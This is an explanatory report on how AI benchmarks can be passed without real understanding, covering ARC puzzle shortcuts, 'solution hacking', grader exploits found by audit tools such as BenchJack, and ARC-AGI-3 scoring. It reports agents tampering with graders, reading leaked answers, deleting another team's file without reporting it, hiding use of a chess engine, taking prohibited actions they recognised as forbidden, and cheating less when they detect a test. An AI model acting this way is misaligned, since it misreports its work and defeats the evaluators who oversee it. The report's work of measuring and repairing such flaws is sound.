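The comparison is unfair because people saw coloured pictures while the models saw numbers. A person looking at a picture can't sort the colours by number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, and say that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are criticising the practice of treating high scores on this same text format as proof of humanlike abstraction. The reply works for that purpose, because if a model got the right grid from colour numbers, it doesn't matter what people would have done. But it leaves open how much of the difference between 27% and 7% comes from how people and models think, and how much from what they were shown.

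The human figure is also uncertain. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and the 7% counts none of these as unintended or incorrect. Leaving them out raises the figure to 9%. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, about the same as o3's and higher than Claude's. It is very unlikely that they all were, because people who understand a puzzle often describe it badly, but the true gap between people and the models could be noticeably smaller than the headline gap.

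A more basic objection is that an unintended rule may be just as good as the intended one. A few demonstrations always fit more than one rule, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Beger and colleagues also say they don't regard unintended rules as wrong. In one of their examples, an "inside and outside" task, Gemini proposed recolouring the magenta cells that touch a black region reaching the edge of the grid. This rule is close to a definition of being exposed to the outside, and it may well work wherever the human concept does. Using it, or counting how often a line crosses a loop, is evidence against a system's understanding only if understanding requires human concepts.

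However, most of the unintended rules can't have been as good as this. When o3 stated a correct-unintended rule on text, it got the test grid right only 55% of the time, compared with 96% for intended rules. All of these rules fitted the demonstrations, but many failed on the test grid. The "correct-unintended" class therefore includes many shortcuts in the strict sense, along with some unfamiliar rules that work.

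People also find rules that the designers did not intend. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 260 people, who solved roughly 80% to 90% of them within three attempts. When people went wrong, they often submitted the same wrong grid. This fits the assumption behind the potemkin framework of Mancoridis and colleagues, that human misunderstandings are few and systematic. Test designers can learn people's usual mistakes by watching enough of them, and add items to catch those mistakes, but they are unlikely to discover a rule like "the second smallest of the least common colour numbers" this way.

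### Newer models

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. Two later studies used newer models, though neither sorted rules by hand in the same way.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They borrowed the idea of asking for several uses of one concept from the potemkin study. Besides solving the usual test grid, a model had to do five things with each puzzle's rule:

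1. write a program that carries it out
2. judge which of five pairs of grids follow it
3. make up a new pair that follows it
4. repair a pair that breaks it
5. work backwards from an output to a possible input

The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary test grids. Each of the five models passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. Gemini and Claude had similar ordinary scores, but Gemini's rate of passing all five extra tests was 20.6 points higher.

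Much of this drop occurs because even occasional slips add up over five tests. To find out whether variety matters in itself, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different kinds of test exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five tests of the same kind, a real but modest difference. They also report that when a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. This adds little, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer.

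*PotARCin* is good evidence that solving one grid does not guarantee that a model can use the rule more widely, even among models a generation newer. It does not show how often those models used shortcuts to produce correct grids, because a model may know the intended rule and still make a mistake when repairing a grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell also warn that a pair of grids that breaks the official rule may fit another rule that explains the demonstrations equally well.

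Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle instead of three. An independent annotator could name the intended concept for almost 97% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Some failures were probably mistakes in writing out the grids. Others are what one would expect if the model used a rule that fit the three demonstrations but only some of the test grids.

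In another experiment, a small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when it had three demonstrations per puzzle, and for 58% when it had 24. The extra demonstrations would have ruled out many partial rules and shortcuts, although more training data could also have helped in other ways.

Mondorf and colleagues then examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. They took two puzzles that shared a label and a third that did not, and checked how often the matching pair was closer together, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where grouping by operation was strongest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". The model seems to form abstractions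 that hold across very different puzzles, but they correspond better to operations than to the designers' concepts. The researchers have not shown that the model relies on these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

### Shortcuts on science problems

Shortcuts also matter on benchmarks of hard science and mathematics problems, where graders usually check only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined the written solutions behind those answers. They call it "solution hacking" when a solution reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, substitutes something like a guess or a search for the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Solution hacking doesn't involve breaking into any system, and the grader works as intended.

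They ask whether a suspicious step replaces something the problem was meant to test, whether it avoids the intended ability or is a legitimate way of using it, and whether the solution establishes the answer or only shows that it is compatible with some of the facts. The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and not in another. For example, solutions to two similar chemistry problems both tested a candidate answer. In the first, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that the proportion of metal was right at 81%, and stopped without calculating the figure for any other salt, so it didn't show that the answer had to be right. In the second, a model derived an equation from the data, tried iron, checked it against all the conditions, and showed why it had to be right by using the equation to exclude the alternatives.

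Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to produce it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until the product matched. They count this as a hack because it replaced the intended number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer correct, even though the solution may not show the skill the problem's author wanted to test. As with the ARC puzzles, some solutions that evaluators call shortcuts are good methods they did not expect.

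To estimate how common such solutions are, Ren and colleagues had PhD specialists classify 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one specialist per solution. The specialists found hacks in 35.2% of them. The researchers then used these judgements to calibrate a panel of three AI models, which did not see the reference answers and never voted on their own solutions. The panel classified solutions to problems at three levels of difficulty. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

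| Problems | Flagged, all models | Flagged, strongest current version of each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because only strong models attempted the textbook problems, while the other two levels also included weaker models such as GPT-4.1. In that column, the rate still rises steeply with difficulty, which may be because models guess less when they can derive the answer.

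These percentages are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though solution hacking by definition requires a correct answer. Interpreting a score requires the share of correct answers that the panel flagged. On the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems together, this share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. It was 21% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy.

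The rates that Ren and colleagues report are better read as rough estimates, which could be off in either direction, than as lower bounds. They call all the rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that the specialists had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. But if few of a model's solutions are hacks, false alarms can outnumber the misses. With these error rates, the panel would overestimate the share of hacks whenever the true share was below about 30%, which may be the case for several of the strongest models. The false alarm rate must be lower than 17% on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, but nobody has measured how it varies on hard ones.

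In a second experiment, which avoids part of this difficulty, the researchers told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer if they had no rigorous solution. Under the strictest instruction, the models declined 22.5% of the problems and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers the panel regarded as hacks. A milder instruction, which allowed search where search was the intended method, nearly halved the rate of flagged solutions and left the share of properly derived correct answers at about 35%. The strictest instruction also led the models to decline some problems they could have solved. This was clearest in physics, where few correct answers had relied on shortcuts and the share of properly derived correct answers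 fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

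## Credit gained by exploiting the environment or the grader

An agent can sometimes get credit by exploiting the environment or the grader, without doing any of the task. AI researchers usually call this "reward hacking", though some use the term for almost any kind of cheating. It differs from guessing through a chemistry problem, as some models did in the study by Ren and colleagues, because a model that guesses still has to produce the right answer.

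People often confuse three kinds of exploit, which need different repairs:

- *The grader accepts work that the agent did not do.* The check covers only part of the task, or the agent can interfere with it.
- *The environment leaks the answer.* The check may be sound, but the agent can find the answer and copy it.
- *The stated objective differs from the intended one.* The designers reward something other than what they want, and the agent supplies what they reward.

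The best-known example of a misstated objective is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing. OpenAI used those points as the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

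The game counted the points correctly, so stricter counting would not have changed the result. The agent had not disobeyed anyone, since it had only the points to learn from. OpenAI needed to reward something closer to racing to get an agent that raced.

### How an automatic grader decides

In a talk called *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), the computer scientist Daniel Kang uses the example of an agent that has to book a flight from San Francisco to Detroit. An automatic grader typically reaches its decision on such a task like this:

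1. The benchmark sets up an environment, such as a copy of an airline's booking system, and gives the agent the task.
2. The agent acts in the environment and then stops or submits its work.
3. The grader collects evidence, such as the final state of the bookings, the results of some tests or the text of the agent's reply.
4. It compares this evidence with a condition that the designers wrote in advance.
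5. If the evidence meets the condition, it records a pass.

At several of these steps, an agent can gain credit without doing the task as intended. It may come across the answer while acting. It may produce or alter the evidence that the grader collects. Even if the evidence is accurate, the agent may be able to meet the grader's condition without doing the work.

Kang found the last of these faults in tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that he says every leading AI developer has used. In one task, a customer asks the agent to cancel and refund a ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses. But an agent that ends the run without doing anything also passes. Kang says in the talk that this idle agent outperforms OpenAI's o4-mini-high, although the written summary names o3-mini.

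A pass on that refund task still shows that the agent did not wrongly refund the customer. But it is no evidence that the agent understands refund rules better than the idle agent does. The idle agent passes with probability 1, so the diagnostic value of a pass is at most 1 when the idle agent is the rival explanation. The idle agent also shows that an agent can exploit a task without being cunning or intending to cheat.

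Kang and his colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on problems like this. It has two main requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent should be able to succeed only by completing the task properly, which the refund task does not ensure. *Outcome validity* means that when the grader records a success, the agent should really have succeeded. SWE-bench, which gives agents real bug reports from software projects and runs tests on their repairs, often fails the second requirement because incorrect repairs can pass the tests. According to Kang, correcting the errors in its "Verified" version changes about 24% of the leaderboard rankings.

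An agent can also benefit from a weak grader without looking for a loophole. KernelBench tests models on writing kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips, but it does not check the kernels on inputs of different shapes. Kang reports that 31% of the kernels from the company Sakana AI that KernelBench marked as correct were wrong. Some may have been honest attempts whose mistakes the tests missed, but these inflate the score as much as deliberate cheating would.

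### What auditors could exploit

In 2026, researchers at Berkeley carried out two large audits of benchmark code, using AI agents to look for flaws. In one audit, they examined 13 widely used benchmarks, including tau-bench, and rated them all at critical risk. They confirmed 45 exploits by writing code that got inflated or perfect scores without solving the tasks.

Some of the flaws were very basic. WebArena tests whether agents can find information and complete tasks on websites, but it stored the reference answers to all 812 tasks as plain text where the agent could read them. In Frontier-CS, the submitted program ran in the same process as the evaluator, so it could change how the evaluator scored it. A task in Terminal-Bench asked for fast code in C, but its tests only checked that the C functions existed and never ran them. An agent could therefore use an existing library for the calculation,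 which would give correct results quickly without showing that the agent could write the C code.

Before this audit, the researchers had improved their tool until it detected all 50 flaws in a catalogue of known flaws. Because they tuned the tool on that catalogue, its perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how many unknown flaws it would miss.

The other audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), introduced a tool called BenchJack and applied it to ten benchmarks, five of which were also in the audit of 13. Wang and colleagues first studied past incidents and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes:

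| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the evaluation |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs or interprets material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output sways an AI model acting as judge |
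| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for expected words, which can appear in a bad answer |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator relies on test results or other signals that the agent can influence |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access |

Most of these flaws let a grader accept work the agent did not do. Shipping the answers with the test is a leak, and excessive permissions can make either problem worse. None of the classes closely matches the misstated objective in CoastRunners. An auditor can spot an exposed answer file by reading the code, but must know what a benchmark's designers wanted to tell whether it rewards the wrong thing.

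BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works and where the evaluator handles material that a tested agent controls. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it like an ordinary test. The exploit can use only the information and actions available to a model during the evaluation.

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. On nine, the exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, BenchJack could exploit less than 90% of the tasks because they were varied.

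BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this total is a poor measure of how exploitable the benchmarks were. Some flaws can't be exploited on their own, and most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were relatively few but tended to expose every task in a benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the evaluator relied on test results produced in an environment that the agent's repair could alter, and this flaw alone made almost every task exploitable.

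Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but a second BenchJack attack showed that the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Repeating the cycle on these four reduced the share from near 100% to under 10% within three rounds, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after a round of patching. Wang and colleagues explain that benchmarks that poorly separate the agent from the evaluator need to be redesigned rather than patched.

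The zeros for WebArena and OSWorld mean that BenchJack could not find another exploit, though a stronger attacker might. The share of exploitable tasks also doesn't measure whether a patched benchmark still accepts legitimate solutions, since a grader that failed every submission would also score zero.

These flaws matter less for the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent can affect the game only by choosing from a short list of actions. It does not submit a program for the evaluator to run or a reply that could sway an AI judge. The agent could still benefit from a fault in a game's rules, or from a leak that let it replay stored moves, as the foundation's harness did on the public games.

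### How often agents cheat

The Berkeley audits show what agents could exploit, but not how many published scores come from exploits, because BenchJack had instructions to cheat and could study the benchmark's code beforehand. An ordinary agent may not find a flaw, or may find it and not exploit it.

The security company Gray Swan measures what agents do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tracker, says that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. It gives these results:

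| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

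That agent behaved badly but did free up space, so Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than getting credit without doing the task. A cheating rate of 62.8% therefore does not mean that 62.8% of a model's passes on another benchmark are false. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, although the gap between them and the worst is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

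Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby data. The models used exploits at rates from 0% to 13.9%, a much narrower range than Gray Swan's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating differently, as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, whether deleting the other team's file counts as cheating would depend on the rules.

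The prompt can also change how often an agent cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Their rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under that prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more in response to anti-cheating prompts.

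*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports results from one environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. Adding an opening sentence to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative. If they hold up, a model that recognises a cheating test could get a low rate there and still cheat more often elsewhere, including on benchmarks that measure ability.

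Agents also copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. After Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents share their work during a benchmark, many of their passes may come from a single exploit.

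Training helps explain why agents look for exploits. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, much as OpenAI rewarded the CoastRunners agent for points. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models trained this way can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward, and that evaluators have to account for models that may have learned such strategies before the test.

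### Whether an exploit shows a lack of understanding

If any agent can use an exploit, whether or not it understands the task, a pass obtained that way is no evidence that the agent has the intended concept. Nor is it evidence that the agent lacks the concept, just as a student who copies an answer may have been able to work it out.

Some agents break the rules of a test even though they clearly understand what the evaluators want. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in AISI's cybersecurity tests but took those actions anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules, but made exceptions for itself.

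An agent that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task without it. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. In 24.4% of its runs, the model had looked up the answer in the project's version history. If it had passed all of those runs only because of the history, its true score would have been about 57%. The corrected score was 76.2%, which suggests that the model could have passed most of those runs without the history.

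However, an exploit can be weak evidence that an agent lacks ability if agents are more likely to cheat when stuck. The models that Ren and colleagues tested may have behaved somewhat like this, since they took more shortcuts on harder problems. If an agent takes any exploit it finds, even on easy tasks, its cheating isn't evidence that it lacks ability. An evaluator therefore needs to know when an agent tends to cheat in order to interpret a run in which it cheated.

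Removing cheated passes from a score can understate what a model is able to solve. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average when the prompt did not forbid cheating. Cheating was involved in 37.1% of those passes, and removing them leaves 26.1%, which Kouremetis calls the solve rate. This is a fair measure of how often the models solved a task honestly, but using it to measure what they could have solved assumes that they could not have solved any of the tasks they passed by cheating. If we assume that the failed runs would fail again, the share of tasks that the models could have solved honestly is between 26.1% and 41.5%. The range is much wider, relative to the honest score, for the worst-affected models, whose scores cheating inflated as much as fivefold.

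Evaluators can often narrow this range by closing the loophole and rerunning the test. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play one of the best chess programs, in what the prompt called a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the tools in its environment as part of its ability. On that reading, the stated objective differed from the intended one, as it had in CoastRunners. However, Astra's failure to disclose the engine makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

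Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In all five new runs, Astra stopped using the engine and lost. Five runs are too few to show that the definition would always work, but the losses do show that Astra could not beat the program by its own play, which had not been clear from its 19 earlier wins.

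## Success by search or chance, and what action counts reveal

An agent can also win a game within the rules without understanding it, by trying actions until something works. This is possible in ARC-AGI-3 games because a player can try another move after a useless one and can see when a level is complete.

The early ARC-AGI-3 games also suited systematic search because they were deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always had the same result. An agent could record what it had tried in each state and then try something else. A person can get out of a maze in the same way, by marking the paths they have tried with chalk, without knowing where the exit is.

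### The 2025 preview competition

In July 2025, eight months before the benchmark's launch, the ARC Prize Foundation released three preview games and invited developers to build agents for them. It received 12 submissions and tested eight on three other games that it had kept private. The number of levels completed decided the ranking, and a separate score compared the agents' action counts with people's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

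| Agent | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Guided random play | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Guided random play | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
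| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The winner, StochasticGoose, came from the research lab Tufa Labs. While it played, it trained a small neural network to predict whether an action would change anything on the screen, and it favoured actions that probably would. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned which parts of the screen respond. Smit, the developer, reports in *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, a set of notes on the code, that the agent wiped the network and its stored experience whenever it reached a new level. So it worked without any representation of a goal and carried nothing forward, even though later levels build on earlier ones. Its 18 levels are a very clear case of success without the intended concept.

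Blind Squirrel recorded each screen it saw as a point in a graph and each action as a link between points. It dropped actions that changed nothing or looped back to an earlier screen. After completing a level, it labelled each screen on that level by its distance from the win and trained a small network on those labels to rank its next moves.

Evgenii Rudakov, who developed Explore It Till You Solve It, later tested an agent that searches without any training, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025). The agent divides the screen into blocks of a single colour, so it can try one click per block instead of one for each of 4,096 cells. It ignores the on-screen step counter, which would otherwise make every state look new, and heads for the nearest state with an untried action. With 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19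 of the 52 levels in the six preview games, compared with nine for random play. In eight-hour runs it typically solved 30. It got stuck on the later levels of two games, which had too many possible states to search.

Rudakov and colleagues also compared random play with Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and made about 4,000 moves per game. On the private games, random play solved six levels and Fluxonian solved five. If levels completed measured understanding, random play would rank above Fluxonian.

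ARC Prize concluded that agents could brute-force a few of the preview games without reasoning. It set out to make later games more resistant.

### Making random wins rare

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the automated checks that the foundation now runs on every game before accepting it. A program first makes up to 50,000 random moves to look for levels that can be beaten by chance. In a longer run of a million moves, random play must not beat any level after the tutorial. Another million-move run covers all the levels and also looks for crashes and other faults.

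Random play may still be able to win a level even if it never does so in a million moves. If an attempt lasts about 100 moves, a million moves amount to 10,000 attempts. When random play wins a level once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that it wins none of them.

The foundation also builds a graph of each level's states, much as Blind Squirrel did during play. From any state, a random player's chance of winning is the average of its chances in the states that the available actions lead to. A complete graph therefore lets the foundation calculate the exact chance of a random win by working backwards from the wins and losses. A partial graph still gives bounds on that chance. The foundation allows at most one random win in 10,000 attempts.

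The first level of ls20, a game in which the player carries a symbol around a map, falls to random play in exactly 1 attempt in 355. This is far above the limit, but the designers allow that in a tutorial level. If *p* is the chance of winning one attempt, the chance of winning at least once in *n* independent attempts is:

**P(at least one win) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

For the ls20 level, 100 attempts give 1 − (354/355)<sup>100</sup>, or about 25%. For a level exactly at the limit, they give about 1%.

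A win therefore quickly becomes weaker evidence of understanding as the agent gets more attempts. Suppose an agent that understands the level always wins, and one that doesn't plays randomly. A win on a single attempt at the ls20 level is then 355 times as likely with understanding as without it. With 100 attempts, at least one win is only about four times as likely. At the 1 in 10,000 limit, 100 attempts reduce the ratio from 10,000 to about 100.

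Even that limit would not stop an agent with unlimited moves. A random player would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of winning a level at the limit. At 20 moves per attempt, that is roughly 139,000 moves, far fewer than StochasticGoose made in the competition. The checks also use uninformed random play, so a level can pass them and still be solved by a smarter search. The graph search of Rudakov and colleagues solved twice as many levels as random play in the same number of moves.

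### How RHAE turns actions into a score

The benchmark's other defence is to make every move count against the agent. This includes resets, which restart only the current level, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. RHAE starts with a score for each level:

**Level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)**

Here *h* is the human baseline for the level and *a* is the number of actions the agent used. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is then a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

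**Game score = min(*W*<sub>done</sub> / *W*<sub>all</sub>, Σ(weight × level score) / *W*<sub>all</sub>)**

*W*<sub>all</sub> is the sum of all the weights, which is 15 for five levels, and *W*<sub>done</sub> is the sum of the weights for the completed levels. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

The formula above applies the 1.15 cap after squaring, as do *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, and *OPINE-World* (2026). An agent therefore reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April 2026 prints the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

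Here is how several agents would score on a five-level game with a baseline of 20 actions per level:

| What the agent does | Level scores | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only level 1, in 20 actions | 100%, then zeros | 6.7% |
| Wins all five levels in 100 actions each | 4% each | 4% |
| Wins all five levels in 40 actions each | 25% each | 25% |
| Wins the first four levels in 10 actions each | 115% each, then zero | 66.7% |
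| Wins the first four in 18 actions each and the last in 23 | 115% each, then 76% | 100% |

In the fourth row, the weighted average would be 76.7%, but the game score is capped at 66.7%, the weighted share of levels completed. An agent can offset extra actions on one level by using fewer on another, as in the last row, but it can't make up for an unfinished level.

The designers score each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. The sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five, so a single total would mostly measure play on the long levels. The designers also give early levels little weight because an agent may win them by chance.

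In official tests of the leading models, the foundation also stops an agent when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The rule is meant to limit costs, since a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but it also leaves the agent very few actions for search. If a random attempt takes about as many actions as the baseline, the agent gets five attempts. Its chance of winning by luck is then about 1.4% on the first level of ls20 and 0.05% on a level at the 1 in 10,000 limit.

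These changes seem to have defeated StochasticGoose. The notes to a podcast episode by MLST (Machine Learning Street Talk), which Tufa Labs sponsors, report that it collapsed once the organisers added efficiency scoring and unseen games. Both changes were made together, so it isn't clear how much each mattered. Tufa Labs changed its approach. Its entry The Duck, which won a June 2026 milestone prize, is a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the lab won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%.

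### Disputes over the metric

LessWrong user momom2 calls the launch claim that humans could solve 100% of the benchmark and AI under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure, RHAE, that would produce the contrast they wanted. momom2 objects to RHAE's noisy human baseline, its squaring, its heavy weight on hard levels, and its caps, which hide superhuman play.

The objection to the baseline is partly right. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the median as the baseline, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it. In the public data that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 12 finished sp80, so the baseline for sp80's last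 level comes from the slower of those two.

A score of 100% therefore means playing at least as efficiently as a typical person who succeeds, and the average person would score much lower. momom2 puts the human average between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates it at 48% on the public games. ARC Prize correctly says that at least two untrained people beat every game, but this is easy to mistake for a claim about the average player.

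The original baseline was even stricter, using the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported at launch. The foundation switched to the median in April 2026 because the old rule depended too much on luck. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. The foundation also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, because a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100% overall. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) documents that the foundation also republished 15 games that day with new human baselines, so earlier scores on the public games are not strictly comparable with later ones.

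The designers square the ratio because they consider half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring reduces the credit to a quarter. This makes a high score harder to get by search, but it also makes low scores hard to interpret. In the five-level example, the agent that won only the tutorial level scored 6.7%, and the one that finished the whole game slowly scored 4%. The second agent gave much better evidence that it learned something, because the tutorial win could easily be luck, while random play would have almost no chance of winning four later levels in 100 actions each.

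Squaring can't explain the gap at launch, though. The foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, so any level it finishes in an official test scores at least 4% under the current rules. A model that finished every game would therefore score at least 4% overall. The models that scored under 1% failed to complete most levels.

The cap on level scores keeps extreme results from distorting the average. The designers imagine a level with a baseline of 20 actions where an AI finds an exploit that takes two. Without a cap, that level would score 100 times the baseline after squaring and outweigh the rest of the game. With the cap, the exploit earns the same score as a legitimate win in 18 actions, so the score no longer reveals the exploit.

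### From few actions to a world model

The designers treat action efficiency as a measure of intelligence. Applied to understanding, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that doesn't know what its actions do has to try them in the game, and each try costs an action.
2. An agent that wins about as quickly as a successful person can't have tried very much.
3. So it must have chosen most of its actions by predicting their results, which requires a world model.

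Before launch, the designers expected AI agents to need many more actions than people, even when they could win. ARC Prize reports that this is still true of brute-force methods, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Whether action counts are good evidence of understanding therefore matters more now than it did when every score was low.

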